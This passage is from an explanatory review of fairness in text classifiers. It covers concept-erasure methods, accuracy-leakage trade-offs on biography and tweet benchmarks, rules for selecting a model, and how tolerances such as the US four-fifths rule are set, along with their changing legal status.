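Akbari and colleagues report that erasure lowered the average parity gap across the 28 professions from 0.0204 to 0.0147 on BERT vectors, or from 0.57 to 0.41 when summed over the professions. With a total gap of 0.41, someone who saw only the predicted professions of equal numbers of men and women could guess each person's gender correctly about 60% of the time. Either the reported gap comes from an early round of erasure, or the probes missed a good deal of information.

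LEOPARD's most aggressive setting has the same problem. The probe's accuracy for gender was 54.1%, 0.6 points above chance, but the parity gaps added up to 0.29. Gaps that large are enough to guess gender correctly 57% of the time when the groups are equal in size. The probe may have been too weak, or the slightly unequal group sizes may have hidden part of the leakage. In either case, the steep last part of a trade-off curve may not end at zero leakage.

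### The 2026 autoencoder

Simai and colleagues also penalize HSIC but protect the remaining information differently. An encoder turns the original vector x into an erased vector z. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from z and the sensitive attribute c. Training minimizes

reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(z, c)

The decoder receives the attribute separately, so the encoder can leave it out of z. The decoder gets all other information about the text through z, so discarding that information raises the reconstruction error. Obliviator is instead designed to keep the HSIC between the new and original vectors high, but Simai and colleagues prove that two representations can have the same HSIC with the original vectors and preserve different amounts of information.

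On BERT vectors of the biographies, the autoencoder, which used no task labels, kept about 74% profession accuracy when gender accuracy was about 56% (chance was 53.7%). At the same leakage, Obliviator kept about 56% profession accuracy without task labels and 61% with them. On the tweets, the autoencoder clearly beat Obliviator without labels, and it matched or beat the version with labels when leakage was low.

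The accuracy lost per point of leakage removed still rises near the end. In a separate test, training for 500 passes through the data instead of 200 lowered gender accuracy from 60.4% to 54.7% and profession accuracy from 76.3% to 72.3%, a loss of 0.7 points of profession accuracy per point of leakage.

Simai and colleagues trained every method five times and reported only the run with the best balance of task accuracy and leakage. The comparison between methods is therefore fair, but a developer who trains once should expect somewhat worse results. Three other kinds of probe predicted gender from the biographies with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, so the low leakage doesn't depend on one choice of probe.

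They also tested directly whether the tweet vectors still depended on race after erasure. The test computes HSIC on new data, then shuffles the group labels 500 times to see how large it would be by chance. For the original BERT vectors, the test detected dependence in all 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. After erasure, it detected none in any sample of that size. With 5,000 tweets, it found dependence in 13 of 20 samples for the mention task and 10 of 20 for sentiment, so some information about race remained.

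### The cost of a method and the cost in the data

The loss can be compared across these experiments on a single benchmark, BERT vectors of the biographies, at a gender accuracy of about 56% in each case. Profession accuracy was between 80% and 81% before erasure.

| Method | Task labels used | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FaRM | No | 55.8% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE | No | 65.5% |
| Obliviator | No | about 56% |
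| Obliviator | Yes | about 61% |
| Autoencoder | No | about 74% |

The studies of FaRM and LEOPARD used weaker probes than the other two, so the true leakage in those rows is probably higher than 56%. The progress is therefore more impressive, because the autoencoder kept the most accuracy under a stricter test.

In 2022, FaRM's loss of 25 points seemed to be due to the correlation between gender and profession. The loss has since fallen to between 6 and 7 points, although the correlation in this dataset hasn't changed, so most of the original loss came from the method. The remaining loss may come from the data, or a better method may eliminate some of it too, so a measured loss is only an upper limit on the loss that erasure makes unavoidable.

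A simulation by Simai and colleagues, in which the true relationships were known, shows how the data can make some loss of information unavoidable. They generated artificial vectors from three independent hidden quantities and a sensitive attribute with four values. Across runs, the attribute ranged from unrelated to the hidden quantities to completely determined by one of them. Erasure always reduced the probe's accuracy in predicting the attribute to about chance, or 25%. The two unrelated quantities remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the related one became harder to recover the more closely it was tied to the attribute, because keeping it would have revealed the attribute.

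The hidden quantities in real texts are unknown, so nobody can separate the two accuracy losses this cleanly. The best available substitute is to compare several methods at the same leakage.

### Four language models

The loss also depends on the model that produced the vectors. Besides BERT, researchers have tested GPT-2, which is similar in size, and two larger models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and DeepSeek with 7 billion. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator's trade-off was about the same for GPT-2 as for BERT, and clearly better for the two larger models. They think more capable models keep gender and profession more separate, which makes it easier to remove one without the other.

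The later comparison by Simai and colleagues supports this only in part. The last column gives the range of results for Obliviator's two variants.

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession before | Profession after, autoencoder | Profession after, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 80.5% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | – | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 84.8% | 76.3% | 50–70% |
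| Llama | about 63% | 83.4% | about 81% | 66–74% |

DeepSeek's final accuracy is about 2 points higher than BERT's, but it started 4 points higher, so it lost slightly more to erasure. Llama lost only about 2 points, but at a much higher leakage, and LEOPARD's curve suggests that removing the last few points of leakage reduces accuracy the most. Akbari and colleagues described the loss for DeepSeek with task labels as mild, but in this comparison accuracy fell from 84.8% to about 70% even with the better variant of Obliviator.

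The models also differ in training data and vector size, not just capability. A BERT or GPT-2 vector has 768 numbers, while a DeepSeek vector has 4,096. For BERT, both studies used the vector of a special token at the start of the text, and for the other models they averaged over all tokens. Four models are too few to separate the effects of these differences, so it is safer for a developer to measure the trade-off on the model in question than to carry over a figure from BERT.

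### When the training sample is skewed

Erasure can greatly reduce accuracy when the sample is skewed, even if the skew has nothing to do with the task. Two studies tested this on the dialect tweets by varying the correlation between dialect and sentiment. The two were unrelated in the 50% split, while in the 80% split African-American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. The table shows sentiment accuracy, with FaRM's race leakage in brackets.

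| | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Obliviator, race at 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| Obliviator, race at 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |
| FaRM | 74.8% (54.2%) | 73.2% (69.9%) | 67.3% (69.0%) | 63.5% (52.1%) |

With no skew, Obliviator could reduce race leakage to 55% at a cost of less than 1 point. In the 80% split, the same leakage cost 14.6 points. FaRM's losses grew in a similar way, from 0.7 to 8.4 points. (FaRM seems to do better than Obliviator in the last column, but its leakage figures come from a weaker probe.)

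The 80% split has the same base rates as the example at the start of this section, but the bound applies here only if the test tweets were skewed as well. Akbari and colleagues don't describe the distribution of the test tweets, though their results suggest that it was balanced. On skewed test data, dialect would be a useful clue to sentiment, so the accuracy without erasure should have risen with the skew, but it fell by 3 points. A strong skew in the test data should also have made the parity gap much larger than the combined true-positive-rate gap, but the two were almost identical, at 0.375 and 0.382.

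If the test data were balanced, the bound was zero and the loss came from the training sample. Suppose that happy tweets look the same in both dialects after erasure, and so do sad tweets. In the 80% split, 80% of one dialect's vectors then come from happy tweets, compared with 20% of the other's. The two sets of vectors can match only if happy tweets look just like sad ones. A method that removes all dependence on race in this sample must therefore either remove sentiment too or treat the two dialects differently. The accuracy of 57.8%, not far above the 50% for guessing, fits this explanation.

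Akbari and colleagues describe this in terms of HSIC. A skewed sample gives a biased estimate of how strongly the attribute and the text are actually related. The obvious remedy is to fit the eraser on a sample in which the attribute and label are related in the same way as in the data the classifier will be used on. This requires task labels for at least part of the sample, even if the erasure method doesn't otherwise use them.

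### When the loss is an artefact

Results like these support the view that some trade-offs between accuracy and leakage are artefacts of the data. Akbari and colleagues argue that a measured trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and may not reflect an inherent link in the real world.

Biased labels can produce the same effect. Suppose a test set contains equally many comments about two groups, and half of the comments about each group really are toxic. The raters label every toxic comment correctly but also mark a fifth of the harmless comments about group a as toxic. The base rates in the labels are then 60% for group a and 50% for group b. The bound implies that a classifier with zero leakage must have an average error of at least 5%.

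A classifier that judged every comment correctly would have this same error. It would call half of each group's comments toxic, so its output would reveal nothing about the group. It would disagree with the raters about 10% of the comments on group a and none of those on group b, an average of 5%. An evaluation would count this 5% as accuracy lost to debiasing, although the raters made all of the mistakes.

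A developer can't tell from the labels alone whether this has happened. The base rates would be the same if 60% of the comments about group a really were toxic, in which case the 5% would be real mistakes. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as labels from a second set of raters who receive clearer instructions. Without it, a developer could blame any loss of accuracy on the labels, and nobody could refute the claim.

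The argument also doesn't apply to every difference between groups. Most surgeons in the biographies are men, and if that is also true of surgeons in general, a larger or more representative sample won't change it. The imbalance may be the result of past discrimination, but a classifier that ignores it will still predict people's current professions less accurately.

For this task, more accurate classifiers could make the trade-off worse. A profession classifier with 80% accuracy makes so many mistakes that, in principle, it could reveal nothing about gender without losing any more accuracy. By the rough estimate above, that stops being possible at about 87% accuracy.

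## How a tolerance is chosen, and by whom

In most published experiments, the researchers choose a point on the trade-off curve using a score on validation data. The choice can also fall to users, whoever operates the classifier, the people it affects, or lawmakers.

### Picking one model from a sweep

In a sweep, the developer trains a classifier at several penalty weights or thresholds and measures accuracy and the gap between groups on validation texts. The developer then discards any model that another model beats on both measures. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) found in *Fair Enough* that earlier papers had used several rules to choose among the rest. Some researchers took the most accurate model, some judged the trade-off curve by eye, and some took the fairest model that lost at most a set amount of accuracy.

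Another common rule in fair text classification is the distance to the optimum, or DTO. It treats accuracy and fairness as two coordinates, with fairness equal to 1 minus the gap, and measures the straight-line distance to an ideal point:

DTO = √[(ideal accuracy − accuracy)² + (ideal fairness − fairness)²]

A lower DTO is better. A model that improves on another in accuracy or fairness and matches it in the other always gets a lower DTO. When one model is more accurate and the other is fairer, which one gets the lower DTO depends on the units. Suppose the ideal is 82% accuracy with no gap between two groups. One developer measures the gap between the groups, while another measures how far each group is from their average, which is half as much. Han and colleagues list both measures among those in use.

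| Invented model | Accuracy | Gap between groups | DTO with the full gap | DTO with the halved gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 10 points | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| B | 74% | 5 points | 9.4 | 8.4 |

With the full gap, B wins, since √(8² + 5²) is less than √(1² + 10²). With the halved gap, A wins easily, even though neither classifier has changed.

Moving the ideal point can also reverse a ranking. In an earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Balancing out Bias* (2021), an ordinary profession classifier had an accuracy of 82.3% and a gap of 16.0 points. A classifier trained on reweighted biographies had an accuracy of 74.7% and a gap of 7.4 points. The paper divides each accuracy and fairness value by the best one in its results, 82.4% and 94.4%, before computing the distance to (1, 1). The reweighted classifier then ranks higher, with a distance of 0.095 against 0.110. Without the division,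 the ordinary classifier ranks higher, with a distance of 0.239 against 0.264.

The ranking changes because no classifier comes close to 100% accuracy on this task. Both models fall far short of 100%, and squaring that shortfall makes each further point lost count for more. Han and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that raising the ideal accuracy favors the more accurate of two models that were tied. Published scores use both conventions. The figures in *fairlib* (2022), which describes a software library from the same group, match the undivided distance, although both papers call the score a "normalized Euclidean distance". *Balancing the Scales* (2024) uses (1, 1) to decide when to stop training and the best observed values to choose among settings. If the ideal comes from the best observed values, adding a method to a comparison can also reorder the methods already in it.

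The selection rule can determine which debiasing method appears best. Han and colleagues applied seven rules to four methods on biographies labeled with gender and economic status, and each method ranked first under at least one rule. INLP ranked first when they selected for accuracy alone. When they selected for fairness alone, they got an INLP model with no gap on the test data and 29.8% accuracy. Professors make up 29.9% of the training biographies, so this model was probably labeling everyone a professor.

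They propose comparing methods by the area under the whole trade-off curve, or under the part of it with acceptable accuracy and fairness. This lets researchers compare methods without selecting a model, but it doesn't help a developer who has to release one. They also concede that DTO assumes users care equally about accuracy and fairness. A developer who relies on DTO therefore accepts some unfairness without stating how much.

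### Asking for a ratio of losses

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, let the user state a preference before training, as a pair of numbers that sets the desired ratio of fairness loss to task loss. Entering (2, 1) sets a target fairness loss of twice the task loss, which favors accuracy, while (1, 3) favors fairness.

Training has two stages:

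1. While the ratio is far from the requested one, the program lowers only the loss that is too high.
2. Once the ratio is close, the program looks for a change to the model that lowers the task loss, the fairness loss and the remaining error in the ratio together, or at least raises none of them.

A small batch may contain no one from a particular group, so the program averages the gradients over recent batches. It also ignores gradients for parameters with small values, which the researchers consider mostly noise.

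They tested toxicity detection on Jigsaw, with race as the sensitive attribute, and profession prediction on biographies from five medical occupations, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The gap in the table is the sum of how far each group's true-positive and false-positive rates are from the overall rates. The figures come from test data, with four random seeds.

| Fairness loss : task loss | Jigsaw accuracy | Jigsaw gap | Biographies accuracy | Biographies gap |
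|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 73.2% | 7.86 | 88.0% | 7.85 |
| 3 : 2 | 72.5% | 5.28 | 87.0% | 7.75 |
| 1 : 1 | 72.1% | 3.47 | 85.3% | 7.84 |
| 2 : 3 | 71.4% | 2.81 | 83.4% | 7.47 |
| 1 : 2 | 70.8% | 2.58 | 81.0% | 6.95 |
| 1 : 3 | 69.8% | 2.55 | 75.8% | 4.25 |

On Jigsaw, moving from 2:1 to 1:1 more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. On the biographies, the same move lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and left the gap unchanged.

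On the biographies, an ordinary weighted sum of the two losses did better than the new method over most of the range. With the weights that most favored fairness, it reached 90.6% accuracy and a gap of 7.38, better on both measures than the new method at 1 : 1 and 2 : 3. Only the new method brought the gap below 7. On Jigsaw, five of the six weight settings gave accuracy above 74% with gaps of at least 5.1, and the sixth gave 50.8% accuracy with a gap of 0.1. The new method found usable models in between, though the weighted sum might have done so too if more weights had been tried.

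The bigger problem is that few users could say what ratio of losses they want. A ratio of 1 : 1 gave a gap of 3.47 on one task and 7.84 on the other, and nobody could have known either figure before training. The ratio also does not limit the gap, since both losses can be high and still have the requested ratio. Du and colleagues add that results for individual professions may not match the preference set for the whole dataset.

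### Changing the tolerance after training

A company may need a stricter tolerance months after release, for instance because a regulator has changed its guidelines. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) use this case in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* to argue for methods that let the company change the tolerance without retraining.

Their method builds on FairBayes, which adjusts the cutoffs of a trained yes-or-no classifier. Normally the classifier answers "yes" when it gives "yes" a probability above ½. FairBayes uses a different cutoff for each group, and a single number t controls both:

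favored group: ½ + t / (2 × the group's share of the data)

other group: ½ − t / (2 × the group's share of the data)

For two groups of equal size and t = 0.05, the cutoffs are 55% and 45%. If the favored group makes up 80% of the data, the cutoffs are 53.1% and 37.5%, so the smaller group's cutoff moves further. The program searches for the smallest t that keeps the demographic parity gap within a given limit. The search uses scores the classifier has already computed, so changing the limit takes very little computation.

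Sakata and Fukuchi add a training step that moves scores toward the strictest cutoffs, which are the furthest from ½, while keeping the predictions accurate. As the limit loosens, the cutoffs move back toward ½ and some answers change. Each change raises expected accuracy, and the gain is larger when the person's score is further from ½. It is 0.2 for a score of 60% and 0.4 for a score of 70%. Loosening the limit therefore regains the most accuracy when many scores lie near the strictest cutoffs.

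The new method was tested on two sets of photographs and two tables of personal data, but not on text. One trained model served ten tolerances. Methods were compared by hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of accuracy and fairness a set of models covers, where higher is better. The new method beat plain FairBayes on all four datasets, but the margins varied widely (0.82 against 0.73 on one, 0.80 against 0.79 on another). A method that needs a new model for every tolerance scored higher than the new method on two of the four.

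The method handles only two labels and two groups, so it would not work for 28 professions. It also requires each person's group as an input when it makes a prediction. Cutoffs that differ by group can also be illegal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests.

Adjusted cutoffs can also look better or worse than they are. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluated such adjustments in eight domains and found five exceptional cases with high disparity. All five reversed when the analysis required a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on held-out data.

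### Showing people the curve first

Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025) argue in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* that people often can't say how much accuracy they would give up for fairness until they see the options. They train one network to generate the final layers of a toxicity classifier for any chosen balance between overall accuracy and equal accuracy across groups. Stakeholders can look at the whole range and choose a balance from it.

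The ends of the range show what this choice involves. The first dataset consists of tweets, with the writer's dialect serving as a proxy for race, and the second consists of comments about women or men. The researchers trained a BERT-based classifier on each dataset twice, once for accuracy alone and once with their fairness loss.

| Dataset and training | Overall accuracy | Majority group | Minority group | Difference |
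|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, accuracy only | 88.8% | 90.4% | 84.5% | 5.9 points |
| Tweets, with fairness loss | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 0.1 points |
| Comments, accuracy only | 84.7% | 86.4% | 82.5% | 3.9 points |
| Comments, with fairness loss | 84.4% | 84.5% | 84.2% | 0.3 points |

On the tweets, closing the difference raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the minority group and lowered it by 3.0 points for the majority. Someone who saw only the 1.5-point drop in overall accuracy would miss that one group gained and the other lost.

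Even these figures omit each group's false-positive rate, which a stakeholder would want to know. Annotators marked 96% of the minority authors' tweets as toxic, compared with 75% of the majority's. A classifier that flagged every tweet by a minority author would therefore be 96% accurate for that group, better than either model in the table, but it would flag all of the group's harmless tweets. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be biased and leave that problem to future work.

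They did not test the idea with stakeholders, so it is unknown whether people who see such a curve make better choices or agree more. The developer also makes many decisions before anyone sees the curve, including which fairness measure goes on the axis and which method produces the points.

Knowing the best achievable trade-off would help people judge whether a poor one comes from the method or the data. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) describes how to estimate the lowest error rate any classifier could reach under a given fairness constraint. For a yes-or-no task, the estimate needs only each example's group and its probability of belonging to the class. Jigsaw's labels, which record the fraction of raters who called a comment toxic, might serve as rough probabilities.

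### Ten people correcting word scores

In the InterFair user study, Majumder and colleagues let ten people correct the bias scores of individual words instead of choosing a point on a trade-off curve. The scores came from He and colleagues' word-level method, and the model's parameters stayed fixed.

A user might write that "Angela Lindvall" is a woman's name. GPT-3, a language model, turned the comment into a label of high, low or no change for each word, and the program moved the word's bias score toward 1 for high or 0 for low. Suppose "model" had a score of 0.8 and GPT-3 labeled it low based on the user's comment. If the program gives the old score and the user's judgment equal weight, the new score is 0.4, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the classifier may now use the word freely. The user changes which words exceed the tolerance while the tolerance itself stays the same.

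One version of the program applies the threshold again to the new scores. Another adjusts the classifier's internal vectors to fit those scores. The second version produced the study's best results. Gender F1 was 0.30 when predictions were fixed, and accuracy rose from 80.1% to 85.2% when users could change them.

The accuracy gain is probably not due to chance in the choice of biographies. With 500 biographies, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about 1.8 points, and both figures appear to come from the same texts, which makes the comparison more precise. The small number of participants is a greater weakness. Majumder and colleagues argue that the right balance is subjective and differs between users, but ten English speakers who already knew about gender bias can't represent that variety. The study also doesn't report how often the ten disagreed, which a developer would need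 to know before letting one person's corrections affect everyone.

The corrections had no lasting effect either, because the system did not store them. A user who explained that a name has nothing to do with a profession had to explain it again for the next biography. Storing feedback would save this work, but it would let a careless or hostile user change the results for others. The researchers monitored the sessions and discarded hostile feedback, which a public system could not easily do.

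The translation step also introduces errors. With 20 examples to learn from, GPT-3 interpreted 71.9% of test comments correctly. Majumder and colleagues still used ordinary language because, in a pilot study, five people without technical training were confused when asked to set word scores directly, while five who had taken a course in the field had no trouble. The public would presumably have the same difficulty if asked to choose a value for a bias threshold.

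### The four-fifths ratio

The best-known legal tolerance is the US four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group, agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. For example, an employer that selects 50% of men and 38% of women has a ratio of 0.76, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related. The National Law Review (2026) notes that the Guidelines define "selection procedure" broadly enough to include AI screening tools.

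The ratio compares how often groups receive a favorable decision, so it is a form of demographic parity. It does not depend on who is qualified, so a classifier that makes no errors has a ratio of 0.25 if it labels 5% of women and 20% of men as surgeons.

Nor can a developer convert four-fifths into a limit on leakage. For two groups of equal size, the last column below is again 50% plus half the difference:

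| Selection rates | Ratio | Difference | Best probe on the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | 10 points | 55% |
| 5% and 4% | 0.8 | 1 point | 50.5% |
| 10% and 0% | 0 | 10 points | 55% |

The first two rows have the same ratio but different leakage. The first and third have the same leakage, but one meets the rule and the other excludes a whole group. Leakage from the representation is even less closely related to the ratio, because the decisions may not use everything the representation reveals.

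The rule's legal standing has weakened since 2025. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, which covers neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. The federal personnel office then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective July 31. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026), the removal has limited practical effect on private employers.

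Mondaq points out that the Guidelines were still in the federal code after the June opinion. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its part of them, and the National Law Review reported a projected final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Employers should check whether that has happened. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses that employers could still be liable for disparate impact after rescission, because Congress wrote it into Title VII. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders consider the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers. A developer can still use 0.8 as a warning sign, but meeting it never guaranteed legality, and federal guidelines may soon no longer include it.

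European law affects whether a developer may hold the data needed to measure bias at all. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems process especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or sexual orientation, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. As part of the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that followed in 2026, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to organizations that deploy them. Anyone who relies on the permission needs to check the final wording. Gender is not in this especially sensitive category, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to it.

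### When a difference and a ratio disagree

The four-fifths rule limits a ratio, while most fairness research limits a difference. In *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) asked five research teams why they had used differences. All five said they had simply followed earlier papers.

Suppose a toxicity classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless comments about one group and 1% of those about another. The difference is 1 percentage point, well within a limit of 5 points, but the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.5, which fails a minimum of 0.8. If the rates were 60% and 50%, the difference of 10 points would exceed the first limit, but the ratio of 0.83 would meet the second.

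The two measures have a simple relationship:

1 − ratio = difference / larger rate

Rates never exceed 1, so one minus the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is always at least as large as the difference between them. A classifier whose ratio is at least 0.8 must therefore have a difference of at most 20 points, but no difference limit above zero guarantees any particular ratio. The two measures disagree most when events are rare. A difference of 5 points means a ratio of about 0.94 or 0.95 when both rates lie between 85% and 95%, but the ratio can range from 0.17 to 0.88 when they lie between 1% and 41%.

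Yeh and colleagues also sampled 1.5 million random classifiers for each of several settings. In one, the classifiers judged whether political statements were lies, and the sensitive attribute was the speaker's party. When the classifiers were not given the party, the differences in error rates between parties were usually small without any debiasing, but the ratios still ranged from 0 to 1. A limit on the difference may therefore have no effect. Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless there is a reason to prefer the difference for a particular application, and they advise anyone who uses the difference to report both.

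Ratios depend on which outcome one counts. If a classifier recognizes 99% of male surgeons and 98% of female surgeons, the ratio of true-positive rates is 0.99. Counting the surgeons it misses gives 1% and 2%, a ratio of 0.5. The difference is 1 percentage point either way. Ratios of rare events are also unstable in small samples, where one more error can halve them. Reporting both the ratio and the difference, along with the underlying rates, avoids most of these problems.

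### A procedure for setting the limit

1. *Name the harm and the person who decides.* If the concern is wrong decisions, measure true-positive and false-positive rates for each group and label. If others will receive the vectors or privacy is at stake, measure leakage from those vectors too.
2. *Divide the data before training.* Keep separate training, validation and test sets, and count the people in each group and label. With 50 female surgeons, a true-positive rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, too wide to check a 5-point limit. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) found that all the algorithms it tested were less fair on new data than in training, especially when examples were few.
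3. *Use new probes.* Freeze the classifier, then train several kinds of nonlinear probe on data with equal groups. Report the highest accuracy next to chance, for the whole dataset and within each task label.
4. *Produce the whole curve.* Train at many settings with several random seeds, including one without debiasing. Show accuracy and error rates for each group, and mark what a classifier would score by always giving the most common label.
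5. *Let the responsible person set the limit on validation data.* State it in points or as a ratio, give the other figure as well, and record the reason. If a score such as DTO makes the choice, publish its ideal point and scaling.
6. *Test once.* Calculate a confidence interval for the gap on the untouched test set. If its upper end exceeds the limit, don't release the classifier, and don't keep adjusting it until it passes on the same data.
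7. *Publish enough for others to choose differently.* Han and colleagues recommend a table of true and predicted labels for each group, from which readers can calculate most other fairness measures. For 28 professions and four groups, that is about 3,000 numbers. Add the selection rule, the probes and the results for every seed.
8. *Keep measuring after release.* The texts and the people in them will change, and a classifier that met the limit on the test set may later exceed it.
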